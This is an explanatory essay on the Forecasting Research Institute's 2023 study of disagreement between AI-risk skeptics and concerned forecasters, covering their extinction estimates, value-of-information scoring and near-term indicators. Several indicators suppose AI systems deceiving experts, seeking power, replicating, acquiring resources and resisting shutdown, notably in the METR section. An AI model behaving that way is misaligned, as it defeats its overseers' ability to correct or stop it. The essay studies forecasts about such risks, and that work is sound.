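# Near-term indicators that AI risk skeptics said would raise their estimates of extinction risk

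## The 2023 study and its skeptics

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid 22 people to argue about whether artificial intelligence will destroy humanity this century. Eleven of them (the "skeptics") thought it very unlikely, and the other eleven (the "concerned group") thought it a serious possibility. FRI asked both sides to look for indicators, events whose occurrence or absence by about 2030 would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results and calls these indicators "cruxes". The skeptics' answers are unusually useful because they said in advance, with numbers, what would make them more worried.

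### Where the study came from

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, estimated the probabilities of various threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from nuclear and biological causes, but the gap was by far the widest on AI.

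*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Surprisingly, the two sides often agreed about what AI would do in the short term.

Readers of the XPT results tried to explain this. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause extinction, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't long enough to absorb them. Others complained that team discussion had declined, or that few of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning. FRI set up the 2023 study partly to check these complaints. It recruited fewer people, had each spend more hours, and chose a concerned group that could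 argue its case well.

### Who took part and what they did

FRI chose the skeptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, picking eleven who had written good rationales and seemed collaborative. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them, and FRI then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Several people in the concerned group also had strong forecasting records, so the two groups don't divide neatly into forecasters and experts. Because FRI picked both groups for their views, neither group's median is an estimate of what superforecasters or AI researchers in general believe.

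Over the eight-week project, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics spent more time partly because they had to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on advanced AI by Holden Karnofsky, and because most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. They also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

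Most of the debate took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarize the other's view before looking for indicators. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's best arguments in roughly the form the other side used. This is decent evidence that the skeptics understood the case for worry, though Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarize.

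Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for indicators. In each two-week round FRI took about eleven promising ones, turned them quickly into forecasting questions and collected "flash" forecasts, on which people spent around ten minutes. That produced 33 flash questions. Four more questions got tighter wording and "in-depth" forecasts of about an hour each. (One of the four, on explosive economic growth, runs to 2070 and so isn't a near-term indicator at all.)

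For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. FRI used these answers and each participant's overall estimate of catastrophe to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

Nobody forecast combinations of indicators, so there is no direct record of what a skeptic would think if several alarming things happened together. This gap matters because they probably would happen together. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the same point in its summary post, where it says that a world in which evaluators find power-seeking AI is also more likely to be one in which AI writes and deploys other AI.

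### The long-run question

All of these conditional forecasts concern one question: "By 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" FRI's definition covers two outcomes. Either humanity goes extinct, or it suffers an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that one of the following holds continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100:

- world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars
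- the human population stays below 1 million

AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a pre-selected panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe the catastrophe would not have occurred without developments in AI after 2022. The panel is hypothetical, since extinction would leave no one to serve on it. If all humans chose to become digital beings, that would not count as a catastrophe.

The definition sets a very high bar. One skeptic calculated that the GDP threshold implies an economic decline of more than 99% and the deaths of at least about 85% of the people now alive. The decline must also last, so a civilization that collapsed in 2090 and rebuilt itself over ten thousand years would not meet the definition.

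An AI takeover that people survived would not count as extinction, however little say they had afterwards. One member of the concerned group cut their estimate from 65% to 55% for roughly this reason, after coming to believe there was a 10% chance that AI would take control without wiping people out. A permanent surveillance state wouldn't count either, nor would a war that killed half the population and left the rest to recover.

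The skeptics gave much higher probabilities when FRI asked about some of these milder disasters separately. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median for the same event was 32%. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population, or a collapse in how people rate their own lives. Before 2100, the medians were 7.6% for the skeptics and 35% for the concerned group. Over the next thousand years, they were 30% and 40%.

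A commenter on FRI's summary post objected to the focus on extinction, which they considered perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The objection is fair, and it affects how to read every number the skeptics gave, because a skeptic could watch AI systems gain real power and become much more pessimistic about the future, yet barely change their estimate of extinction risk.

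### The estimates before and after

| Group | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics disagreed enormously with each other, which their median doesn't show. The skeptic who entered the group's lowest starting figure said it was a typo. Even with that corrected, the highest and lowest skeptics finished a factor of 20,000 apart, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 170. Three of the eleven skeptics ended at 1% or above, although FRI had recruited them for being below 1% on the narrower question of extinction.

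Little of the change in estimates came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk, which had increased after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to fix the typo. One of the four who lowered their estimates later reversed part of the cut, doubling their forecast only because most other people's were higher.

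On a call, another skeptic guessed that there was about a 50% chance of events in the next seven years changing their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realized that if they expected to be more worried later, they should be more worried now, because today's probability ought to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold in future. They multiplied their estimate by ten during the call, which brought it to only 0.00001%.

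### Why the skeptics' numbers were so low

The skeptics expected AI to become very capable but doubted that this would lead to extinction. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

The skeptics' most common argument was that extinction requires many steps. As a skeptic whom FRI calls Flint put it, "It will take a series of outcomes to achieve extinction". Someone has to build a superintelligence, it has to be misaligned or malevolent, human control has to fail completely, and the system has to kill everyone, all before 2100. If each step is uncertain, the chance of all of them happening is small. The concerned group understood this argument but replied that survival also requires many things to go right, and that several of them look unlikely to people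 who think alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) is hard. A person's estimate depends heavily on which framing they start from, and it's hard to see any event before 2030 settling the disagreement.

Killing everybody would also be very difficult. People live in many places and conditions, and some would survive most of the disasters anyone described. This is presumably a large part of why the median skeptic gave mass death a much higher probability than existential catastrophe.

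Many skeptics also distrusted the kind of argument made for AI risk. Gus complained of risk assessments "based on thought experiments not evidence", and Blake compared the worriers' scenarios with fears about the Y2K computer bug. They were thinking mainly of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would all seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Some skeptics granted that this was possible, perhaps even likely under certain conditions. But as a group they wanted to see AI systems behave this way before giving the hypothesis much weight, and they saw no strong reason to expect that an AI would want to harm large numbers of people.

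The skeptics also expected safeguards to work. James thought AI experts underestimated how many guardrails there would be and how much even imperfect ones could help. Dean expected testing, security measures, restrictions and better alignment methods to be in place before anyone built a superintelligence.

The skeptics' views rested on an expectation of slower change. FRI asked for the year when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Skeptics pointed to the many jobs that machines have repeatedly failed to complete, usually citing self-driving cars, and to physical skills lagging behind cognitive ones. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

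Near-term events would affect some of these arguments much more than others. A convincing demonstration of dangerous behavior would bear directly on the skeptics' distrust of theory, and a serious failure of control would undercut their confidence in safeguards. Neither would provide much evidence that killing eight billion people is easy.

Rosenberg and colleagues also write that many skeptics regarded even their own low forecasts as worryingly high, though the paper supports this with only a handful of quotations and no count. Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Blake reported being risk-concerned, and being in the skeptic camp only for giving a much lower number than some other people.

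### When an indicator counts as settled

To "resolve" a question is to settle it as yes or no under its written criteria. A question about whether an event will happen by a deadline can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but normally can't resolve no until the deadline. If the event had not happened by the end of 2025, a question with a later deadline was therefore normally still open.

Some questions close on January 1, 2030, two of the in-depth ones close on December 31, 2030, and many give the deadline only as "by 2030", which leaves it unclear whether 2030 itself is included. A few cannot resolve early because they depend on a measurement at a set time, such as a survey of superforecasters in 2030 or a Gallup poll released on the first day of that year. The question about a war between major powers could in effect resolve as "no" a year early, because the war must have lasted at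 least a year by January 1, 2030, and so would need to begin by about the start of 2029.

The fact that an event hasn't happened yet is still some evidence that it won't happen by the deadline. Suppose someone gave an event a 20% chance of happening between the end of the study and January 2030, and thought it equally likely at any point in between. If it hadn't happened by October 2026, about halfway through that period, their estimate for the remaining time should have dropped to around 10%. But most of these events presumably become more likely as AI systems improve, so more of the probability falls late in the period, and the absence of an event in the first half is weaker evidence.

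FRI does not appear to have published official resolutions for any of the questions as of October 2026. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a further paper by the same authors, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 and does not seem to have come with any either. Several questions also depend on expert panels that, as far as outsiders can tell, have not met. Any status given to an indicator is therefore a judgment about whether public events meet the published criteria, and FRI could rule differently.

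An indicator is **resolved** if public evidence plainly satisfies its criteria, or if its deadline has passed without that happening. It is **arguably met** if an event satisfies the criteria on one reasonable reading but not on another. Otherwise it is **open**.

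## How far the skeptics expected each indicator to move them

The median skeptic expected to learn essentially nothing about AI's long-run risk from half of the 36 questions that close by about 2030, and very little from most of the others. A question can score low for different reasons, and it takes some arithmetic to tell them apart.

### How FRI scored a question

An indicator is good if a person is unsure how it will turn out and would change their estimate a lot depending on the result. FRI combined these two properties into a single number, the value of information (VOI), which measures how much a person expects learning the result to improve their forecast of the catastrophe.

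Call the catastrophe U and the indicator C. Rosenberg and colleagues define VOI as

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where P(U|C) is the person's estimate of catastrophe if the indicator happens, and

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. One way to score forecasters is to take the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. D(q, p) is the expected improvement in that score from moving from p to q, if q is the right probability. The code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post that follows FRI's own implementation, uses base-10 logarithms, and with that base the formula reproduces FRI's published figures.

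FRI gives the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance of the catastrophe and a 35% chance of an indicator. She would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 28% if the indicator happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't.

- If yes, D(0.28, 0.20) = 0.00797. Multiplied by 0.35, that gives 0.00279.
- If no, D(0.157, 0.20) = 0.00266. Multiplied by 0.65, that gives 0.00173.
- The sum is 0.0045, which is FRI's figure.

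This number means little without something to compare it with, so FRI divides it by the most anyone in Alice's position could learn, which is what she would get from an oracle who told her for certain whether the catastrophe happens. That maximum is the entropy of her current estimate, −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p), which at 20% comes to 0.217. Alice's question is worth 0.0045/0.217, or 2.08% of the maximum. (The base of the logarithm cancels out in this step.)

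FRI chose a logarithmic measure because it considers a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than a change from 15% to 18%. However, D alone is almost nine times larger for the second change. Dividing D by the maximum reverses the order, giving about 4.9% for the first change and about 0.8% for the second.

A hypothetical skeptic starts at 0.1%, gives an indicator a 1% chance of happening, and would rise to 1% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, their estimate falls to (0.1% − 1% × 1%)/99%, or about 0.091%. The VOI is 0.000063, about 1.8% of the 0.0034 maximum for someone starting at 0.1%. It is this low, despite the possible tenfold increase, because the skeptic sees a 99% chance that their estimate will barely change.

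Those invented inputs match the skeptics' published medians for one real question, on whether the testing organization METR or a similar group will find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. But FRI reports a median VOI for that question of only 0.76 millionths, and a median of 0.90% of the maximum. These figures don't match the invented skeptic's or each other, because FRI took each median separately, and the middle person on one measure may be far from the middle on another. For example, the skeptic called Blake started at 0.20%, gave a yes on the METR question a 15% chance, and would move only to 0.22% if it happened. That yields a VOI of about 0.75 millionths, almost exactly the group's median, but just 0.012% of Blake's maximum. Skeptics with much smaller starting estimates could have a similar absolute VOI and a far higher percentage.

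### Why a skeptic can't expect to move much

Mathematics also limits how far any skeptic could expect to move. Under the rule that one skeptic ran into during a call, today's estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates a person might hold later. Suppose someone at 0.1% sees a probability r of later being at 1% or higher. Those cases contribute at least r × 1% to the average, and the remaining cases can't contribute less than zero. So r × 1% can't exceed 0.1%, which means r can't exceed 10%.

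Even a 10% chance is possible only if the person's estimate falls to exactly zero in all other cases. If they can't imagine it falling below 0.09%, the chance of it reaching 1% is at most about 1.1%. In general, nobody can coherently assign more than a 1 in k chance to their estimate rising to at least k times its current value.

Some participants gave incoherent answers, in which the event's probability multiplied by their estimate of catastrophe given the event exceeded their overall estimate of catastrophe. FRI asked them to revise these answers and discarded the six sets, out of 647, that stayed incoherent. It also discarded seven sets that implied a catastrophe was either impossible or certain if the event didn't happen, believing these to be mistakes. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* instead keeps inconsistent forecasts, on the grounds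 that a question that makes someone rethink their starting estimate must be informative. This reasoning has some merit, but rethinking is hard to distinguish from carelessness in a ten-minute forecast.

In absolute terms, much of the skeptics' small movement comes from the limit that a low starting estimate puts on how much a person can learn. The maximum value of information (VOI) for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is about a seventieth of the maximum for someone who puts it at 25%. The best question for the concerned group had a median VOI 40 times that of the best question for the skeptics, but only about twice as high as a percentage of the maximum.

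The limit doesn't explain why the questions scored such low percentages of the maximum. A skeptic who put extinction risk at 0.1% could coherently have given some event a 5% chance and said it would raise their estimate to 1%. That question would have scored about 10.5% of the maximum, roughly nine times the median for the skeptics' top-ranked question.

Percent of maximum also only partly corrects for a low starting point. If the hypothetical skeptic had started at 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, and still expected an event with a 1% chance to raise that estimate tenfold, the question would have scored about 1.0% instead of 1.8%.

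### The ranking

The table lists, in FRI's order, every near-term question whose median VOI for the skeptics was distinguishable from zero. "If yes" and "if no" are the skeptics' median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe in each case.

| Indicator | Chance | If yes | If no | VOI (millionths) | % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 160 | 1.15% |
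| Top superforecasters see a 90% chance of technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 7.2 | 0.45% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election, undirected | 0.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 3.4 | 0.03% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after power-seeking | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 1.7 | 0.04% |
| International AI safety body includes US and China | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.3 | 0.03% |
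| US adopts 5 of 12 listed AI policies | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 1.1 | 0.02% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI, unasked | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% | 0.91 | 0.03% |
| METR or similar finds replication, resource-gathering and evasion | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.76 | 0.90% |
| Two AI-caused disasters, the second larger | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% | 0.48 | 0.01% |
| AI shows sustained deception of experts | 5% | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.47 | 0.12% |
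| War between major powers | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.41 | 0.00% |
| Agreed theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.39 | 0.01% |
| One AI-caused disaster | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.33 | 0.01% |
| Two AI-caused disasters (flash version) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.19 | 0.00% |
| 15% of Americans call AI the top problem | 5% | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| METR finding (flash version) | 1% | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.0055 | 0.05% |
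| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| US adopts 4 of the 12 policies (flash version) | 15% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

Each figure is a separate median, and different people answered different questions, so no row describes a typical skeptic. For example, both conditional estimates for the question on lethal technology are above 0.10%, which is impossible for one person whose initial estimate is 0.10%.

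The order of the questions also depends heavily on the measure. By percent of maximum, the METR question ranks second instead of eighth, and only four questions exceed 0.1%. It's probably best to treat those four as the skeptics' main near-term indicators, along with a few unlikely events that would change their estimates a great deal.

The other 18 questions had a median VOI of zero, or too close to zero to matter. They covered:

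- **AI capabilities and their effects:** sudden efficiency gains, general-purpose robotics, reliable coding, solving a famous mathematical problem, out-forecasting superforecasters, AI-written review articles and popular apps, 4% annual US growth, technology and communications companies making up over 70% of the S&P 500 stock index, and costly or deadly cyberattacks
- **Politics:** mandatory testing in the US, a six-month international pause, partisan division over AI, a leading lab in a non-democracy, and armed conflict between China and Taiwan
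- **Alignment and AI goals:** alignment researchers becoming less worried, a language model that never describes violence, published examples of instrumental convergence, and agreement from scientists in other fields that it is likely

Six of these also had a median of zero for the concerned group, including mandatory testing and faster US growth. A zero may reflect the question's wording more than the underlying idea. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered to the risk, but the question about it required four peer-reviewed examples, and Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show one. People who expect weak papers to meet the criteria will learn little when that happens.

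Individuals did find questions that mattered to them. For each participant, FRI picked out the question with the highest VOI for that person. Among the skeptics, the median of these personal bests was 9.53% of the maximum, compared with 5.29% in the concerned group. FRI translates the skeptics' figure into a person at 1% who gives an event a 20% chance, and who would go to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. This is a serious change of mind. It disappears from the ranking because the skeptics didn't agree on which question would produce it. (Picking the highest of several dozen noisy scores also inflates the result, for both groups.)

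FRI also recalculated VOI using the skeptics' answers about how they would react to each event and the concerned group's probabilities that the events would happen. This helps separate disbelief in an event from indifference to it. The METR question's VOI rose from 0.76 to 91 millionths, and that of the question on two escalating disasters rose from 0.48 to 28 millionths. These questions had scored low largely because the skeptics didn't expect the events. Nearly all the questions at zero stayed there, since an event's probability doesn't matter to someone who considers the event irrelevant.

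Combining the two groups' answers like this creates a problem. A skeptic who accepted the concerned group's 25% probability for the METR finding, and still thought the finding would justify a 1% estimate of catastrophe, would have to put the risk of catastrophe today at 0.25% or more. The skeptics' long-run estimate is therefore already low partly because of their doubts about what AI will do by 2030.

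### Red flags

FRI uses "red flag" for an event that would raise someone's estimate substantially if it happened, however unlikely they think it is. In the table, red flags are the questions with the highest "if yes" figures, and many of them rank low on VOI. The largest is the pair of escalating disasters, which would raise the median skeptic's estimate to 1.3%, but the median skeptic gave it only about a 1 in 400 chance. For someone who started at 0.1% and shared those two estimates, the question's VOI would be about 0.7% of the maximum. That is less than half the figure for the invented skeptic, whose estimate would rise less but who thought the event more likely.

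Rosenberg and colleagues also list the METR finding and an election swung by AI as red flags. (They give an estimate for the election of 1.5% in the discussion and 1.0% in the tables, without explaining the difference.) Both of these, like the disasters, would show that AI was more dangerous by 2030 than the skeptics expected. The disasters would also suggest that people had failed to control AI, which the skeptics thought unlikely.

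VOI is useful for deciding in advance which questions to watch. Once an event has happened, it no longer matters how unlikely it seemed, so the "if yes" column is the relevant one. Even the largest red flag in that column would leave the median skeptic's estimate at about a fifteenth of the concerned group's final median of 20%.

"Green flags" are events that would make someone less worried. They can lower a skeptic's estimate only slightly in absolute terms, because an estimate of 0.1% can fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A collapse in AI investment would halve the median skeptic's estimate, which is a large proportional change but a tiny one compared with the concerned group's estimates.

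### What would move the concerned group

The near-term questions with the highest value of information (VOI) for the concerned group were mostly about alignment. The top one was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, would say by 2030 that their own probability of an AI existential catastrophe had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their estimate of extinction risk to 6% if it happened. Its VOI was 2.43% of the maximum. War between major powers ranked next, followed by the METR finding and an agreed solution to the alignment problem.

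The median skeptic gave a 3% chance to the researchers becoming that much less worried and wouldn't change their own estimate either way, so the indicator was worth nothing to them. Gus explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they couldn't convince him now, he had little reason to follow them later, though it would depend on why they had changed their minds. Presumably most participants didn't intend to defer to anybody. If people whose reasoning you trust become less worried, something has probably happened that would reassure you too, but you can't infer this from a change of mind by people whose reasoning you distrust. To the concerned group, superforecasters becoming more worried was worth slightly more than nothing, at 0.43% of the maximum.

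The answer to this question would also probably widen the gap between the groups. Riley, in the concerned group, had an estimate of 30% and would lower it to 15% on a yes or raise it to 33.8% on a no, while a skeptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. FRI calculates that their disagreement would grow by about 10% in expectation. That result depends on blending their two probabilities of a yes, and Claire's was only 1%. Using Riley's probabilities alone, the expected estimate is still 30%, so the expected gap doesn't change in percentage points.

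One question asked whether alignment would have an in-principle theoretical solution that "most people who thought about this carefully agree should work", as judged by experts chosen by the concerned group. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, the largest fall for any question in the study. The skeptics' median would stay at 0.10%, and FRI writes that a solution would not change their predictions at all.

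In an appendix, FRI counts how many people would move in each direction. Seven of the ten skeptics who answered would be less worried after a solution, and three would be unmoved. Some rows of that appendix look swapped (it lists all seven concerned participants as becoming less worried after a major war, although their median rises to 40%). But this row fits the skeptics' median VOI for the question, which is slightly above zero and couldn't be if most of them had given no update. A solution would apparently reassure most skeptics, but by too little to shift the group's median.

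The concerned group said their estimate of extinction risk would also fall, to 8%, if a language model existed that would never describe violence, whatever the input. Several said the requirement for robust theoretical reasoning mattered to them because meeting it would mean researchers understood these models far better than they did in 2023. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered said it would not change their estimates.

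The skeptics put so little weight on these questions partly because they had several other reasons to think extinction unlikely. Removing one of many dangers does little to change the estimate of someone who never thought that danger was the main one. The skeptics also had no say in choosing the judges.

### How far to trust the numbers

Each group had only eleven people. To see how much the ranking depended on chance, FRI simulated other groups by repeatedly drawing eleven people at random from the real eleven, allowing repeats, and recalculating the medians each time. The skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of these simulated groups. The question on US policies ranked above the next one down only about half the time, and further down the list the order was mostly noise. The concerned group's leading questions kept their ranks more consistently. The test can't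 correct for how FRI chose the participants, since every simulated group is drawn from the same hand-picked people.

The figures for the top question also come from only seven skeptics, and four of the thirteen discarded sets of answers were for that question, so 1.15% is an imprecise estimate. The question may still be the best indicator FRI found for the skeptics.

Most of the forecasts were "flash" forecasts, which took about ten minutes. Where FRI asked nearly the same question in a longer, in-depth version, the answers could differ greatly. The skeptics' estimate of catastrophe after a METR finding was 0.25% in the flash version and 1.00% in the in-depth one. Their estimate after two escalating disasters was 0.32% in the flash version and 1.30% in the in-depth one. Both in-depth estimates are about four times as high, so the other flash questions may understate how far the skeptics would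 move. But fewer skeptics answered the flash versions, and two questions are weak evidence of a pattern.

The answers to the policy questions look less reliable. The skeptics gave a 15% chance that the US would adopt at least four of twelve listed policies, then a 50% chance that it would adopt at least five. In the concerned group, the escalating disasters went from a red flag at 37% to a green flag at 17%, and individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. FRI itself cites the change from red flag to green flag as a reason to doubt that the forecasts are robust.

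FRI calculated the "if no" estimates from each person's other answers. This guarantees that the person's numbers are consistent, but it hides any confusion that a direct question might have revealed. The problem is small for unlikely events, because the "if no" estimate has to be close to the starting estimate anyway, but for likely events a small error in the other answers can change it considerably.

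Participants could also have read a conditional question such as "What if the US passes AI regulation?" as asking about the effect of the regulation alone, or about a world in which regulation has passed, perhaps because of some frightening event. FRI replies that participants' written reasons suggest most took the second reading. If so, the figures work as signals about the state of the world, but they don't show whether participants thought a policy would help.

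A related problem, especially with the red flags, is that someone who expects AI to be safe may imagine that any "yes" will be a technicality, while someone who expects danger imagines a real warning sign. They could give very different forecasts of their reactions even if they would react identically to the same event. FRI concedes that better wording would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

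People may not know how they will react to an event. Concerned participants often didn't expect policy changes to affect their estimates much, but a few cut their estimates substantially during the project because of attention from policymakers. Conditional forecasts are also hard to learn from, because if an event never happens, nobody finds out how it would have affected anyone's opinion.

FRI replies more broadly that nobody had applied these measures to AI forecasting questions before, so there is no benchmark for whether 1% of the maximum is poor. It suggests that better questions may exist and notes that events before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about a risk that runs to 2100. These answers are reasonable, but they don't settle whether the skeptics' estimates are hard to change or FRI asked the wrong questions.

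The most serious gap may be the lack of any forecast for several indicators happening together. Suppose two events would each raise a skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If they were independent evidence, both happening would justify an estimate of about 9%. If the second only repeated what the first had shown, the estimate would stay at 1%. Under the rule about averages, a skeptic who would go to 9% can't give both events together more than about a 1.1% chance, but FRI's data don't show which estimate any skeptic would have given.

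People may also disagree about which indicators are redundant. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of two crises. Someone who treats both as tests of institutional competence learns little from the second, while someone who treats them as separate problems learns from both. Until someone asks the skeptics directly, multiplying the increases in the table together could badly exaggerate how worried they would be, and taking only the largest could badly understate it.

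## An evaluator finding that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid deactivation

The METR question scored near the top for both groups as a percentage of the maximum, and FRI expected it to narrow the disagreement between the groups more than any other question.

### What would count as a yes

In April 2023, a moderator on the project's forum asked the skeptic Blake whether a real example of instrumental convergence would be more worrying than the theory. The moderator imagined a future language model that hacks into bank accounts and spends the money on computing power to get better at predicting text, but admitted having no idea whether this was plausible. A second moderator then pointed Blake to a question FRI had just added about METR, which was called ARC Evals at the time.

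The in-depth version runs to December 31, 2030. It resolves yes if there is credible evidence that METR, or a project with similar goals, has established that state-of-the-art models have three abilities:

- **Replication:** they can devise detailed, executable plans for duplicating themselves without direct human intervention.
- **Resources:** they can independently obtain the physical, digital or other resources they need to operate and replicate.
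- **Deactivation:** they can successfully resist attempts to shut them down when operating "in the wild", outside a controlled environment.

The evaluator must see these abilities in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them, but it sets its own standard for what counts as effective. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group, decides whether another project's goals are close enough to METR's. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts tries to work out what most of them believe.

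These criteria are stricter than they first appear in that the question would stay open until an evaluator drew the required conclusion, even if an AI system had already escaped and copied itself around the world. They are looser in what they require of the model. The replication criterion needs only a workable plan, and the model may act on a tester's instructions.

The deactivation criterion was the hardest to interpret. A commenter on FRI's summary post couldn't tell how difficult the task had to be. An AI system might have to keep copies with several cloud providers, so that the others could replace any copy someone shut down. Or it might have to break into secure private computing clusters and run there in a decentralized way. The commenter thought the second task was much harder than anything else in the criteria, because frontier models need specialized hardware, and compared it to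 work for a team of human engineers.

This objection is serious because a yes would be much less alarming under the reading that is easier to satisfy. Wesley, in the concerned group, had the same problem during the study, writing that his forecast depended enormously on what would count as resisting shutdown.

### The answers, and what an hour's thought changed

FRI asked nearly the same question first as a flash forecast and then in depth. These are the medians:

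| | Skeptics, flash | Skeptics, in-depth | Concerned, flash | Concerned, in-depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 1% | 1% | 40% | 25% |
| Catastrophe if yes | 0.25% | 1.00% | 20% | 25% |
| Catastrophe if no | 0.15% | 0.10% | 12% | 22.78% |

With more time, the skeptics were just as doubtful that an evaluator would find these abilities, but they apparently took such a finding more seriously. The concerned group became less confident that an evaluator would find them, and if none did, the group would be far more worried than in the flash version.

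Thinking for longer probably doesn't explain all of this. The skeptics thought a no was nearly certain, so the 0.15% in the flash column should be close to their starting estimate. This suggests that those who answered the flash version started out somewhat higher than the full group of eleven. The flash version also named only METR and left out the detailed criteria, so people may have pictured a toy demonstration, which would be less worrying than a yes that required realistic tests.

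FRI's figures for the in-depth version also conflict. The main tables list 1.00% for the skeptics, while an appendix gives their median update as a rise from 0.1% to 0.25%. For the concerned group, the appendix gives a rise from 22.9% to 30.5%, which exactly matches the numbers of one participant, Yael. Most likely, the appendix describes the participant with the median update, while the tables show the median of everyone's final answers. In that case the figures could both be right, and the tenfold increase would describe the change in the skeptics' median rather than a typical skeptic's update.

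The skeptics' probabilities of a yes ranged from 0.0001% to 25%, with eight of the eleven at 4% or below. The concerned group's ranged from 3% to 60%. Two skeptics would not change their estimate of catastrophe after a yes, and two others would raise it to 5%.

One of those two was Gus, whose initial estimate of extinction risk was 0.5% and who put the chance of a yes at 3.5%. By FRI's formula for the value of information, his answers make the question worth about 8.8% of his maximum, nearly ten times the group's median. He thought a strong yes would mean that people were building systems that were hard to control and moving toward acting independently, even if the systems weren't misaligned. The other was Kim, whose initial estimate was 0.02% and who put the chance of a yes at 0.1%. Kim feared an undetectable AI virus that a single mistake or one angry person could set off, but still considered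 extinction unlikely. Kim said a lot would depend on whether the result was real or had merely passed "a toy model threshold of some researchers".

### Why James would not be alarmed

James was the only skeptic who said he didn't think the three abilities were very likely to be dangerous. He gave five reasons:

- The models might only barely have the abilities.
- The question asks what models could do in the wild, and doesn't require any to be loose there.
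- Nothing in the criteria says that the AI harms people, by accident or on purpose.
- A yes would probably lead people to work harder on alignment and guardrails.
- The AI need not be able to improve itself.

The first two are fair points about the wording, and other skeptics shared them. Ash could imagine the criteria being met "in an underwhelming way". Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to conclude that the criteria had technically been met. Blake, who put the chance of a yes at 15%, said the figure would be "far, far lower" if the question were about a leading model doing these things unprompted in the wild. When these skeptics gave a yes a high probability, it was partly because they thought a yes would mean little.

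James's point about harm seems weaker to the extent that an AI system could be hard to stop without aiming to hurt anyone. His prediction about guardrails is stronger, and some of the concerned group agreed with it. A yes would slightly reassure Zoe, because it would show that evaluators were able to catch the behavior by 2030. Riley thought a better policy response and a shorter time to dangerous AI might cancel each other out.

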